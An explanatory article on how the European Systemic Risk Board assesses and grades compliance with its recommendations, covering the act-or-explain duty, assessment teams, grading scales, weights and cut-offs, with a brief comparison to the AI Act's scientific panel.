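# How the European Systemic Risk Board grades responses to its recommendations, and what a body issuing alerts about AI models could learn from it

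## What does the European Systemic Risk Board ask for, and why does it grade the answers?

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the European Union body that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole, rather than to any single bank or insurer. It is based in Frankfurt am Main, and the President of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs it. When it finds a significant risk, it can issue a warning and can also recommend what particular authorities or governments should do. It cannot force them to act, but it can ask them to report what they did. It grades those reports and publishes the grades if the recommendation was public.

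Other expert bodies, such as the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act, are in a similar position. The panel's independent experts can formally alert the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, to a suspected risk, but they cannot deal with the risk themselves. A body that can only raise alerts needs a way to tell good responses from poor ones, and the ESRB has had a published method for doing so since 2013.

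### Origins and purpose

Until 2008, financial regulators mostly supervised firms one at a time, as Joyez, Massengo and colleagues recall in *European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), an anniversary article for the Banque de France. This approach, called microprudential supervision, can miss risks that firms share. For example, every bank in a country may look sound on its own books while all of them lend against the same overpriced houses. Macroprudential oversight focuses on what firms have in common and how trouble spreads between them.

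In November 2008, during the financial crisis, the European Commission asked a group led by Jacques de Larosière how to repair European supervision. The group reported in February 2009 and proposed, among other things, an EU-level body to oversee risk in the system as a whole. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) established that body, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), in November 2010. Its preamble states that responsibility for system-wide analysis had been scattered among authorities at different levels, and that no mechanism ensured that warnings and recommendations were followed up and turned into action. Checking on responses was therefore part of the ESRB's job from the start.

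The version of the European Union regulation in force since November 2025 defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy of the Union, or of one or more member states, and the functioning of the internal market. The words about individual member states were added in 2019 and make it clear that a housing bubble in one country can qualify. The definition also extends beyond banks, because any intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree. This is why the ESRB has issued recommendations on subjects as different as cyberattacks and crypto-assets.

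### What the ESRB recommends, and to whom

A warning identifies a risk, while a recommendation proposes a remedy and must include a timeline for the response. The ESRB can adopt a warning by simple majority. Adopting a recommendation, or publishing either document, requires two-thirds of the votes cast.

Most recommendations contain several lettered requests, some of which are divided into numbered parts. Each numbered part, such as A(1), is a sub-recommendation and receives its own grade. The ESRB's first recommendation, from September 2011, concerned lending in foreign currencies. If a household earns in one currency and owes in another, its debt can grow suddenly when the exchange rate moves. The ESRB's *Annual Report 2013* sets out the recommendation's seven parts, A to G. Among other things, the ESRB asked national supervisors to make borrowers more aware of the danger, ensure that new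 loans went only to people who could withstand a severe exchange-rate shock, and have banks hold enough capital against the risk.

Some requests go well beyond routine supervision. In December 2011 the ESRB asked member states to give a national authority a legal mandate for macroprudential policy, which meant new legislation. A 2025 request concerned stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to hold a steady value) issued jointly by entities inside and outside the EU. According to the ESRB's annual report for 2025, it asked the Commission either to treat such schemes as not permitted under current EU rules or to develop safeguards against the risks.

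The recipients of recommendations are called addressees, and none of them is a private firm. The ESRB may write to the Union as a whole, member states, national supervisors and the national authorities responsible for macroprudential measures. It may also write to the Commission about EU legislation, and to the three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. The 2019 amendment added the ECB in its role as a banking supervisor and the authorities responsible for winding up failing banks. EUR-Lex's official summary of the regulation, *European Systemic Risk Board*, links that amendment to the banking union, which had moved much of the supervision of euro-area banks to the ECB since 2014. To change how banks behave, the ESRB has to persuade one of these public bodies to act.

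By July 2025 the ESRB had issued 18 warnings to individual countries and eight recommendations on residential real estate. Many of the remedies are borrower-based measures, which are limits on mortgage lending set by reference to the borrower or the home. One such measure caps the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan divided by the value of the home. A loan of €160,000 on a home worth €200,000 has a ratio of 80%. Iceland caps the ratio at 80% for most buyers and at 90% for first-time buyers. Other borrower-based measures limit the borrower's total debt, or the regular payments on it, relative to income.

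### Act or explain

Article 17 of the regulation sets out the duty known as "act or explain". An addressee must tell the European Parliament, the Council (where the ministers of the member states meet), the Commission and the ESRB what it did in response to a recommendation, and "substantiate any inaction". If the ESRB decides that an addressee has not followed the recommendation or has not adequately justified doing nothing, it informs the addressee, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant European supervisory authorities, under rules of confidentiality. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may then invite the ESRB's Chair to present the decision, and the addressee may ask to take part in the discussion. The procedure ends there, and Article 17 does not provide for fines or orders to comply.

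The ESRB's recommendations are not binding, so an addressee may lawfully decline to act, but an EU regulation requires it to reply. The ESRB's annual report for 2025 calls this arrangement "comply or explain". A warning issued without a recommendation creates no duty to reply, although the ESRB is also tasked with monitoring what follows from warnings.

In 2013 addressees reported to the ESRB and the Council. The 2019 amendment added the Commission and the elected Parliament, so an addressee with a weak justification must now give it to those two institutions as well.

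### Why the answers need grades

In its handbook on assessing compliance, the ESRB (2016) acknowledges that it has no formal enforcement powers, so it seeks compliance through peer pressure and public reports on how far each addressee complied.

Publicity is the simpler of the two. The General Board, the ESRB's decision-making body, decides case by case whether to publish a recommendation, and it must first give the Council enough notice to react. Addressees of a public recommendation have the right to publish their own views in reply. The ESRB's *Recommendations* page explains that recommendations are published because disclosure can help compliance. The legislators of 2010 wrote more cautiously that it can help "in certain circumstances". The regulation offers no evidence that governments and supervisors respond to publicity in this way.

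Peer pressure depends on who sits on the General Board, which adopts the recommendations and, a few years later, approves the grades. The governors of the 27 national central banks hold most of the votes, although a member state may in some cases send a representative of another authority that leads on financial stability. The other votes belong to the ECB's President and Vice-President, a representative of the Commission, the heads of the three European supervisory authorities, and four people from the ESRB's advisory committees. National supervisors attend without a vote. Members may not hold a position in the financial industry or in a central government, and they must act in the interest of the Union as a whole. Since many central banks also receive recommendations, a governor whose institution has done badly may be sitting among the colleagues who approve its grade.

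The Advisory Technical Committee brings together representatives of the central banks, the national supervisors and the EU authorities. The assessment teams that grade the answers work under it. The Secretariat, which the ECB provides, handles daily business, collects the addressees' answers and supports the teams. In 2013 it had the equivalent of only 23.3 full-time staff, while member institutions other than the ECB contributed about 45 to the ESRB's working groups and chair positions. With so few staff of its own, the ESRB has to borrow most of its expertise from institutions of the kind it grades.

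The ESRB grades the answers, rather than simply publishing them for readers to judge, partly because there are so many. The recommendation on foreign-currency lending had seven parts and went to supervisors in 27 countries, which makes 189 responses, each an authority's description of its own conduct. Peer pressure depends on comparison, and a reader cannot easily compare 27 national reports on different legal systems. A table with one grade in each cell makes it easy to see which authorities are lagging. The handbook accordingly lists consistency and comparability among its aims, alongside transparency and accountability.

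The more serious reason is that "act or explain" leaves someone to decide how much action is enough and which explanations are good enough. Even whether a country has acted can be debatable. In July 2025, Austria kept its 90% limit on the loan-to-value ratio but made it non-binding. If the ESRB had asked Austria for such a limit, reasonable people could disagree about whether the country still had one. Accepting every explanation would let addressees ignore any recommendation by sending a letter, while accepting none would mean treating recommendations as binding, which the law does not allow. The arrangement's usefulness depends on where the ESRB draws the line between these extremes, and the regulation requires only that the justification be "adequate".

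In its annual report for 2013, the ESRB called drawing these lines a "sensitive exercise" and concluded that it must rest on transparent rules. This is partly self-protection. If a body without powers tells a finance ministry or a central bank that its reasons are insufficient, the body will have to defend that judgement, and it can do so more easily if it can show that it applied the same standard to everyone else.

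### The handbook

The rules first appeared in July 2013 as the *Handbook on the follow-up to ESRB recommendations*. A notice from the regulatory news service MLex, *European Systemic Risk Board* (2013), described the plan to publish assessments as an attempt to give the ESRB's requests more force, but wrongly called those requests binding.

Under the 2013 method, an assessment team looked at five aspects of an addressee's action. It asked whether the measures were final or only planned, whether their content met the recommendation's objectives, and whether the legal and economic environment and the available staff would support them. It also checked whether the addressee could get round the recommendation in practice and whether the response covered every element. For inaction, the team assessed only the completeness, quality and substance of the justification.

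The ESRB first tested its grading method on responses to its recommendation on foreign-currency lending. National supervisors had to report by deadlines in June and December 2012, but the ESRB did not publish the handbook explaining how it would judge their answers until July 2013. The General Board approved the results that October. It is impossible to know whether any supervisors would have answered differently had they seen the method first, but this sequence fell short of the transparency the handbook was meant to provide.

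The revised *Handbook on the assessment of compliance with ESRB recommendations*, dated April 2016, goes some way towards preventing a repetition. It is for both the people who draft recommendations and those who grade the answers. Drafters should set clear deadlines, provide reporting templates, indicate how much each request counts towards the overall grade and, where necessary, spell out detailed criteria for compliance. An addressee can then see in advance much of what the graders will look for. The handbook also sets out the scale for grading responses, and its seven grades already appear in the 2013 results.

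That edition is still in use ten years later. Assessment teams applied it in a January 2026 report on the exchange of information about foreign bank branches, and again in a June 2026 report on cyber incidents. The June report covered one part of a larger recommendation from December 2021, in which the ESRB asked the three European supervisory authorities to map the legal and practical obstacles to a common EU response to major cyberattacks on the financial sector. The authorities delivered their analysis by the deadline of 16 July 2025. A team of four examined it and found the authorities "largely compliant", the second-highest grade for action, according to the ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026). The grade was published four and a half years after the request, but the recommendation had given the authorities most of that time to respond.

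## Who does the grading, and how does an assessment run?

Staff on loan from central banks and financial supervisors do most of the grading, often while their own employers are among those being graded. The ESRB's handbook divides the process into four phases: drafting, preparation, assessment and communication. Its indicative timeline allows six to nine months for the assessment and twelve months until publication, but the Advisory Technical Committee approves a specific timetable for each assessment. Recent reports have come close to the twelve months. The ESRB's January 2026 report on foreign bank branches appeared just over a year after the national authorities' reporting deadline, and its June 2026 report on cyber incidents appeared about eleven months after the deadline for the three European supervisory authorities.

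### Drafting with the grades in mind

Drafters set the deadlines, templates, weights and compliance criteria. Where relevant, they should also explain how much the size of the risk in a country affects what the ESRB expects of it. The General Board can change any of these guidelines. The assessment team can later propose changes to the criteria, subject to approval by the Advisory Technical Committee and the General Board.

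In practice, drafters have left some of this work to the graders. For the request that the ESRB graded in June 2026, the recommendation contained only formal criteria, such as consulting the ECB and the ESRB. The assessment team had to work out what would make the analysis of obstacles good enough, and it also set the weights.

The January 2026 assessment covered a September 2019 recommendation in which the ESRB asked authorities to share information about branches that banks run in other countries, so that the host country could judge the risks. It also asked the Commission to look for legal obstacles to this sharing, and the European Banking Authority to write guidelines and monitor the exchanges. The team judged the national authorities by the same standards and weights as in an interim assessment published in 2021. It had no such precedent for the Commission and the European Banking Authority,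 and chose the weights for the requests made to them itself.

### Choosing the team

Under the handbook, the expert group that drafts a recommendation should in principle also grade the responses. The institution that chaired the drafting should nominate the chair of the assessment team whenever possible, and other interested ESRB members can join. The Advisory Technical Committee appoints the chair and approves the team's members. Their employers must give them enough time for the work or send a substitute. The ESRB can use external consultants only in exceptional circumstances.

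The teams are small. The January 2026 team had five members: Anna Dobrzańska of Poland's central bank, who chaired it, and four others from the central banks of Greece, Norway, Croatia and Portugal. With support from three members of the Secretariat, they assessed 33 addressees: the authorities of 30 countries (the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the ECB, the Commission and the European Banking Authority.

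Jari Friebel of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, chaired the June 2026 team of four. The other members came from BaFin (Germany's financial supervisor), the Central Bank of Ireland and the Banque de France. Their task was much narrower because the three supervisory authorities had submitted a joint report on a single request. The team assessed the report jointly and gave all three authorities the same grade.

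Under rules meant to keep the grading impartial, assessors should not assess the member state they are nationals of or the institution they work for. At least two assessors must also examine each addressee, which the ESRB calls "four-eyes review". In January 2026 each assessor evaluated about seven addressees, and a colleague then checked the work. When the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled the grade.

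### From the first reading to a provisional grade

Addressees send their completed templates to the Secretariat by the deadline in the recommendation. Only the General Board can extend that deadline. A late report can lead to a lower grade, or even a finding of non-compliance, because the team may be unable to make an informed assessment in time.

The ESRB does not apply this rule automatically. When the January 2026 team began work, six of the 31 addressees of the information-sharing request had not reported, and neither had the Commission or the European Banking Authority, so the team had to write to them for their answers. The ESRB had moved the Commission's deadline from the end of 2022, and the European Banking Authority's from the end of 2023, to 20 June 2025. It did not extend the periods under review, so the Commission's 2026 grade covered what it had done by the end of 2022. None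 of the eight late addressees received a poor overall grade.

The team starts with a pre-assessment, a first reading to find missing information and contradictions while there is still time to ask about them. Members form an initial view of how far each part of the recommendation has taken effect and draft reasons for the possible grades. They also identify what should go into the implementation standards, the table that sets out what conduct earns which grade.

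The team can therefore settle the standards after it has seen the answers. This order has a practical reason, since assessors who know what addressees did can write standards that distinguish between the cases in front of them. But they can also, even unintentionally, set standards that produce a result they already favour. The General Board has the final say on the standards, but it decides on them as part of the finished report, after the grades have been filled in. Reusing earlier standards, as the January 2026 team did for the national authorities, largely avoids the problem.

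The team then carries out the main assessment in two ways. One assessor can consider everything a single authority has done, which shows how its measures fit together in its own legal system. Another can compare all the authorities' answers to one request, which makes it easier to notice when two countries did much the same thing but received different grades. The team can do both in parallel and compare the results.

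Comparing answers can also expose mistakes in what addressees report. In the January 2026 assessment, some authorities in banks' home countries reported sending information to host-country authorities that had not mentioned receiving any. When the team contacted the hosts, most confirmed the exchange but explained that it had served the routine supervision of individual banks. The team excluded several exchanges because the recommendation covered only information for macroprudential purposes. It could not make the same check with authorities in the United Kingdom, because they were not addressees and it had no mandate to contact them.

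A consistency review follows the main assessment and covers the grades and the reasons for them across the whole report. If the team is large enough, assessors who did not do the original grading should carry it out. If the team has worked in both directions, the Secretariat usually does it. In January 2026 the second assessors checked consistency while reviewing their colleagues' work.

### A chance to improve the grade

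Before the grades become final, some addressees can send more information in a stage known as remedial dialogue. Under the handbook, it is open to every addressee with a provisional grade of partially compliant, materially non-compliant, non-compliant or inaction insufficiently explained. In January 2026 one such grade on any sub-recommendation was enough to qualify. All the addressees concerned replied and received a better grade as a result.

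Addressees with better provisional grades have no equivalent right, but the team may contact anyone whose answer lacks essential information, and it may choose to talk to addressees for other reasons. The June 2026 team, for example, advised the supervisory authorities as well as grading them. It held an informal dialogue with them in December 2025, partly to identify remaining gaps and to agree on how to develop the response to cyberattacks.

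Remedial dialogue is fair to addressees whose first answers were incomplete or who misunderstood a question. It is less useful for catching grades that are too high, because an authority given an undeserved top grade has no reason to correct it. The team has to find such errors itself, by comparing answers or through its second assessors.

### Approval and publication

The team submits its report to the Advisory Technical Committee. If the committee has substantial comments, the team must amend the report or explain why it has not. The team may also need to contact addressees again. The committee then has to approve the result. If the committee has only minor comments or none, the report goes straight to the General Board, which can approve it at a meeting or in writing.

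Under the general voting rule in the EU regulation, the General Board needs a simple majority of the voting members present to approve grades, compared with two-thirds to adopt a recommendation. The Chair breaks ties. The *Decision of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2025* (2025) introduced a simplified approval procedure for some matters that the Advisory Technical Committee has already discussed. The procedure covers only listed tasks under other EU laws, and compliance reports are not on the list.

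An addressee that disagrees with the adopted report may ask the ESRB to attach an annex recording its disagreement. The annex does not change the grade, and the handbook has no appeal procedure.

The Secretariat sends the report to the Council together with the addressees' official responses. A finding of partial compliance, non-compliance or unjustified inaction leads to the formal notice described in Article 17. The results may also go to the EU's finance ministers and the Economic and Financial Committee.

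If the recommendation was public, the ESRB then publishes a summary compliance report on its website. The full report describes in detail what each addressee did, while the summary need only give the main findings. The January 2026 summary shows a grade for every national authority but mostly explains the grades in groups. Other published reports are more detailed, such as the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023) on mortgage risks, which discusses Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden separately, over more than 40 pages.

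That report was the third and final assessment of the same recommendations. After an assessment is published, the General Board can order a full reassessment, a survey or a simple update if it sees a need or if new risks emerge. A recommendation can also provide for several rounds from the start. For its recommendations on mortgage risks in Germany and Austria, the ESRB assessed reports due by June 2023 and expected further ones by June 2025.

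### Should peers grade one another?

The best argument for peer assessors is that they understand the work. In June 2026 the team found that the supervisory authorities' analysis of obstacles was rather theoretical, partly because the authorities had run few exercises. It noticed that problems with legal mandates and information sharing recurred under several headings, so a single EU-level measure might resolve more than one of them. It also doubted that the analysis was detailed enough to support new legislation. An outsider with a checklist could have confirmed that the report arrived on time and covered the required topics, but would have struggled to make these criticisms.

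Criticism may also carry more weight when it comes from peers. A central bank, for example, may find it harder to dismiss criticism from another central bank than from a consultant. The handbook offers no evidence for this.

The overlap between drafters and graders is harder to defend. People who wrote a recommendation know what they meant by it, which helps when the text is vague. But they may be too keen to show it succeeded, or too reluctant to accept that an addressee had good reasons to ignore it. Members from other institutions can offset these tendencies, but the handbook does not set a minimum number of them, and it treats continuity between drafters and graders as the ideal.

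The January 2026 team agreed with the European Banking Authority that the guidelines the ESRB had requested were unnecessary, which is some evidence that assessment teams can reject the ESRB's original view. But the ESRB does not disclose in its report whether any of the five assessors had helped to draft that request, so the case is weak evidence of how drafters behave when they grade their own work. Many of the original drafters may also have moved on, since the ESRB had adopted the recommendation more than six years earlier.

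Reciprocity is also a concern, because all five assessors in January 2026 came from countries that were being graded. The recusal rule prevented a Polish official from grading Poland, but not from grading Greece while a Greek official graded Poland. The ESRB named the assessors but did not publish who graded which country. Even without a bargain, officials who expect to be graded next time may prefer a forgiving standard for everyone.

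A second assessor does little to prevent this kind of leniency. They can catch a colleague's mistake or an obvious favour, but if both assessors come from institutions that the ESRB grades, they have the same reason to be generous. Written standards help more, because they limit how far an assessor can raise a grade without anyone noticing. A consistency review by the Secretariat would bring in people who do not work for a national authority, although the ECB provides the Secretariat and was among the addressees in January 2026.

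The handbook also allows a standing team of 15 to assess compliance. The *Decision of the European Systemic Risk Board of 16 December 2015* (2015) sets out rules for this team, whose main job is to examine measures that countries take against systemic risk. The Secretariat chairs it. Nine members come from national central banks, and the rest from the Secretariat, the ECB, the Commission and the European Banking Authority. When the team examines the appropriateness of a national measure, members from the country that proposed it temporarily lose their status and nobody replaces them. If the team cannot agree, it may give the General Board both a majority and a minority view. Using this team would separate drafting from grading more clearly, although most of its members would still be peers.

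The General Board still gives final approval under all of these arrangements. It has 37 voting members, and in January 2026 at least 31 of them came from a country or institution that was receiving a grade: the 27 national members, the two from the ECB, the Commission's representative and the head of the European Banking Authority. The regulation requires members to be impartial, but not to abstain on their own grades. Excluding everyone with a stake from the vote on the report would have left at most six members, short of the 25 needed for a quorum.

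A governor faces some practical limits at this stage. The report includes written standards and reasons, and anyone who wants a better grade must persuade colleagues whose own countries had to meet the same standards. But outsiders cannot tell whether a governor argued for a better grade, because the Board's proceedings are confidential and any account it chooses to publish must not identify individual members.

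## How is a response turned into a grade?

Assessors first grade each part of a response in words. They then convert those grades into numbers, take a weighted average and convert the result back into words. Most of the judgement is in choosing the initial grades and the weights. The ESRB usually publishes both, so a reader can often recalculate a result.

### The scale

The ESRB's handbook has five grades for addressees that took action.

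| Grade | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | 1 | The addressee meets all the requirements. |
| Largely compliant | 0.75 | The addressee meets almost all the requirements, and only negligible ones remain. |
| Partially compliant | 0.5 | The addressee meets the most important requirements, but with some deficiencies. |
| Materially non-compliant | 0.25 | The addressee meets the requirements only to a degree, which leaves a significant deficiency. |
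| Non-compliant | 0 | The addressee meets almost none of the requirements, even if it has taken some steps. |

Addressees that did not act receive one of two other grades. "Sufficiently explained" counts as 1, the same as full compliance, because a good enough reason for not acting also satisfies "act or explain". "Insufficiently explained" counts as 0.

These definitions leave much to the assessors' judgment, such as which requirements are negligible. In 2019 the ESRB asked Belgium for legally binding limits on risky mortgage lending. Belgium's central bank instead issued non-binding expectations, effective from January 2020, which lenders could depart from if they explained why. In its September 2023 report on mortgage risks, the ESRB acknowledged that this did not meet its request for a binding measure. It also found that in 2021 buy-to-let lending still exceeded the central bank's own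 tolerance for high loan-to-value ratios. But the overall share of new loans with high ratios had fallen, and the assessment team judged the measure "largely compliant" because it served the purpose of the recommendation. A stricter team could have treated legal force as one of the most important requirements and given a lower grade.

### Implementation standards

Implementation standards, tables that show which conduct earns which grade, are meant to narrow this discretion. The team writes a table for each sub-recommendation and can use fewer grades where the request does not allow fine distinctions.

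A recent example comes from the June 2026 assessment of the three European supervisory authorities' analysis of obstacles to a common response to cyberattacks. The ESRB's standards for that analysis were, in condensed form:

| Grade | What the team had to find |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | A clear and adequate map of the obstacles, with substantial analysis of their consequences, the benefits of removing them and, where appropriate, suggestions for action |
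| Largely compliant | A clear map and explanation of the obstacles, but without the extra depth and detail that the authorities could have provided at this stage |
| Partially compliant | A map and some analysis, but too little to give adequate assurance of clear explanations in the final report |
| Materially non-compliant | An analysis that is too narrow and does not explain the obstacles clearly |
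| Non-compliant | An analysis that is unlikely to provide useful feedback, omits significant areas and gives no sign of covering them later |
| Sufficiently explained | No analysis, but a sufficient justification |
| Insufficiently explained | No analysis and no justification |

To earn either of the top two grades, the authorities had to consult the ECB and the ESRB and map the obstacles clearly. The depth of the analysis determined whether they were graded "fully" or "largely" compliant.

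The authorities met part of the higher standard, since they proposed remedies for the Commission, for themselves and for others. They also adequately covered the obstacles identified by the July 2025 deadline. But the team wanted more detail on some of them, particularly information sharing and how existing crisis arrangements fit together, and it could not tell whether the authorities had found every obstacle. It distinguished between hurdles, which authorities can overcome in the normal course of their work, and impediments, which are more serious barriers. The report mostly described hurdles, and the team concluded that no impediment was currently preventing the common response from operating. The team graded the analysis "largely compliant".

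The grade is reasonable, but the standards alone did not determine it. Two careful readers could disagree about whether an analysis is "substantial". The words "at this stage" are also difficult to apply, because the team attributed the lack of depth partly to the authorities' limited experience of exercises and real incidents. If the authorities could not yet have known more, they had arguably done what the standard required at that stage. The team's view that some passages could have been more specific better justifies the lower grade.

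The team may also have written its standard for "largely compliant" to fit the authorities' report, since a team can finish its standards after reading the answers. The standard describes a report that "lacks the extra depth and detail" it could have had. In its findings, the team wrote that the authorities' report "lacks the extra depth and insight" needed to be sure of a complete analysis.

Standards can be much more concrete when the ESRB recommends a specific measure. In December 2021 it recommended that Germany limit the loan-to-value ratio of new mortgages. Under the ESRB's July 2024 standards, full compliance required a legally binding limit, or a non-binding one if German law did not permit a binding one. A limit in the final stages of approval could earn "largely compliant". The authorities were partially compliant if they had found that they needed a limit but had not introduced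 one, and materially non-compliant if they had carried out only some of the assessments and had not begun the procedure for introducing a limit. These standards also contain some vague language, but an outsider could check whether a limit exists or is awaiting approval. A comparable test for the quality of an analysis is harder to write.

### Content, proportionality and reporting

In the housing assessments, the team grades three elements of each sub-recommendation separately. In the September 2023 assessment, the content of the measure counted for three-quarters of the score, while proportionality and reporting counted for one-eighth each.

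Reporting covers whether the addressee sent complete information on time. Under the July 2024 standards, a complete report that arrived late could earn the full value of 1 if the addressee sufficiently explained the delay. With a weaker explanation it earned 0.5, and with an insufficient one 0.25. A report that arrived on time but lacked some essential information also earned 0.5.

Proportionality means that the action expected depends on the size and nature of the risk in the addressee's country. Under the handbook, a team may also consider the addressee's legal powers. Proportionality affects the content grade, because a country facing a small risk may not need a strict measure. The housing teams also graded it separately. Belgium received full marks for proportionality after its central bank required formal compliance reports only from lenders with at least €1 billion in domestic mortgages.

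An addressee can also act disproportionately by doing too little. Denmark received "insufficiently explained" for proportionality on two requests to tighten mortgage rules because its authorities had identified risks and then failed to act on them. The same failure also lowered Denmark's content grades for those requests.

Proportionality makes up an eighth of the score, and most addressees can earn those marks easily. In its March 2021 housing assessment, the ESRB considered an addressee fully compliant on proportionality unless there was evidence that it had acted disproportionately. The July 2024 standards list all seven grades for proportionality but note that assessors were unlikely to use four of them. For many addressees, the proportionality grade therefore does little to distinguish a good response from an average one.

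The split between the elements has changed. In March 2021 content counted for only two-thirds, and proportionality and reporting for one-sixth each. The ESRB described its 2023 method as consistent with the earlier one, but the new split makes it harder for high marks on proportionality and reporting to offset a weak measure, which can change a grade. A partially compliant measure with full marks on the other two elements scores 0.67 under the 2021 split, which is enough for "largely compliant" under the handbook. Under the 2023 split it scores 0.625 and remains "partially compliant".

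The June 2026 team used only two elements, weighting the analysis at 90% and reporting at 10%. The authorities received full marks for reporting on time, so their score was 0.75 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.775, which is "largely compliant". Reporting had so little weight that even a zero for it would have left them with 0.675 and the same overall grade.

### Weights between requests

If a recommendation contains several requests, each request also needs a weight that reflects how much it matters. If the drafters have not set the weights, the assessment team does.

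In its January 2026 report on foreign bank branches, the ESRB gave a weight of two-thirds to exchanging information and one-third to signing memoranda of understanding, which are voluntary agreements on how authorities will cooperate. The team considered the exchanges more important. For the Commission, looking for obstacles in EU law counted for 40% and proposing changes to remove them for 60%. Results therefore counted for more than preparation, although another team could easily have chosen slightly different weights.

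In the 2021 housing assessment, the team mostly used equal weights because it considered the requests similarly important. But weighting recommendations equally gives individual requests unequal weight when some recommendations have more parts than others. In 2023, Denmark's recommendations A, B and C counted for one-third each, so each of B's three parts counted for one-ninth. A single request under A, to strengthen banks' capital, had three times the weight of a request under B to tighten limits on borrowers. If the drafters had given each request its own letter, equal weighting would have produced a different score for the same conduct.

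### The four steps

The handbook illustrates the calculation with an imaginary national supervisor and three recommendations, A, B and C. The steps are:

1. Grade each sub-recommendation against the implementation standards and convert the grade into its number.
2. Calculate the weighted average of the sub-recommendations within each lettered recommendation.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the lettered recommendations.
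4. Convert the final number back into a grade.

The supervisor is largely compliant with A(1) and fully compliant with A(2). It is partially compliant with the first part of B, has sufficiently explained its inaction on the second, and is materially non-compliant with the third. It is largely compliant with C(1), which carries three-quarters of the weight of C, and fully compliant with C(2).

| Recommendation | Weight | Calculation | Score |
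|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.75 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 | 0.875 |
| B | 0.25 | (0.5 + 1 + 0.25) ÷ 3 | 0.583 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 | 0.8125 |
| Overall | | 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.583 × 0.25 + 0.8125 × 0.25 | 0.786 |

The handbook gives 0.57 for B and 0.78 overall, apparently because of rounding. With either figure the supervisor is "largely compliant", although the overall grade does not show its poor result on B(3).

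When a team grades several elements of each sub-recommendation, as in the housing assessments, it has to average those grades too. A team can also leave out a step, as the January 2026 team did when it didn't combine recommendations A, B and C into one score because each had gone to different addressees.

The ESRB does not always use this method. For an interim assessment, the handbook lets drafters choose a simpler test, such as compliant or non-compliant. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the ESRB also set the method aside in its recommendation on monitoring debt moratoria, which let borrowers postpone payments. Its compliance report explains that the crisis called for a swift overview (ESRB, 2021).

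### Converting the number back into a grade

Under the handbook, a score of at least 0.9 is "fully compliant", at least 0.65 is "largely compliant" and at least 0.4 is "partially compliant". The handbook puts the boundary between "materially non-compliant" and "non-compliant" at 0.15 in one row and 0.158 in the next, which leaves a small gap, probably by mistake. The January 2026 team used 0.15 and the June 2026 team used 0.158.

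Each of the main cut-offs is 0.15 above the value of the grade below it. "Partially compliant" is worth 0.5, for example, and "largely compliant" starts at 0.65. An addressee whose results are divided between two neighbouring grades therefore needs at least 60% of the weight in the higher grade to receive it overall, and an even split earns the lower one. A supervisor that is fully compliant with half of a recommendation and largely compliant with the other half scores 0.875 and is graded "largely compliant".

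The June 2026 team departed from this pattern and set the cut-off for "largely compliant" at 0.67, without giving a reason. The January 2026 team had still used 0.65, so this was not a general revision. The change did not affect the result, because no combination of grades under the 90% and 10% weights produces a score between the two cut-offs. It could matter under other weights, such as the 2021 housing split, where the partially compliant measure that scores exactly two-thirds would meet the 0.65 cut-off but not the 0.67 one.

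Inaction is graded in separate bands. A score of at least 0.65 is "sufficiently explained", and anything lower is "insufficiently explained". In January 2026 the team used "sufficiently explained" as an overall grade only if an addressee had received it for every sub-recommendation. Three of the 31 addressees of the information-sharing request met that condition. For the other 28, the team counted accepted inaction on some sub-recommendations towards an overall grade for action.

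Denmark's 2023 result shows how much a cut-off can matter. Its authorities were late with their information, so they received only "partially compliant" for reporting on all five requests. The three elements produce these scores:

| Request to Denmark | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: strengthen banks' capital | 1/3 | 0.9375 |
| B(1): monitor housing risks | 1/9 | 0.9375 |
| B(2): tighten limits on borrowers | 1/9 | 0.25 |
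| B(3): require larger down payments | 1/9 | 0.25 |
| C: reform housing and tax policies | 1/3 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 0.64, just below the 0.65 needed for "largely compliant", and the ESRB graded Denmark "partially compliant". Full marks for reporting, which counted for one-eighth of each score, would have added 0.0625 and raised the average to 0.70. On these figures, Denmark missed the higher grade because it reported late.

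The ESRB called Denmark "materially non-compliant" with recommendation B as a whole, but the scores for its three parts average 0.48, which falls in the band for "partially compliant". If the team used 0.25, the value for material non-compliance, for the whole of B, Denmark's overall score would have been 0.56, and it would have remained "partially compliant" even with punctual reports.

### When a request does not apply

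The team sometimes leaves a request out of the calculation. In 2019 the ESRB asked Finland to change its law so that the authorities could limit mortgage borrowing relative to income. Under sub-recommendation B(1), the authorities were to use non-binding limits until the law changed, and under B(2) they were then to introduce binding ones.

The law had not changed by the first assessment, which covered the position in October 2020. The team marked B(2) as not applicable and gave it a weight of zero. A request with zero weight has no effect on the average, whereas an accepted explanation for inaction is scored 1 and counts towards it. The handbook's scale does not include "not applicable".

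Two years later, Finland still had not made the necessary change to the law, and the team again left B(2) out of the calculation in the 2023 report. By then, Finland's financial supervisor had issued a non-binding recommendation that a borrower's debt payments, calculated under stressed conditions, should not exceed 60% of net income. The team judged this fully compliant with B(1), the only remaining request, so it graded Finland "fully compliant" overall.

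This was fair to the supervisor, which could not use a power the law did not give it. But the ESRB grades the member state as a whole, and a state can change its laws. In 2021 the team had counted the incomplete legal framework under a separate request, for which Finland was "partially compliant". The 2023 assessment did not cover that request, so the missing law did not lower Finland's grade. B(1) and B(2) would normally have had equal weight, so if the team had treated the lack of binding limits as unjustified inaction and scored it zero, Finland would have scored 0.5 and been "partially compliant".

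## When does doing nothing count as full compliance?

Inaction counts as full compliance when the assessment team accepts the addressee's reasons and grades it "sufficiently explained". Otherwise the team grades it "insufficiently explained", which earns no marks. The team has no intermediate grade for an explanation it doubts, although it can grade a measure "partially compliant" and award 0.5.

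### What makes an explanation sufficient?

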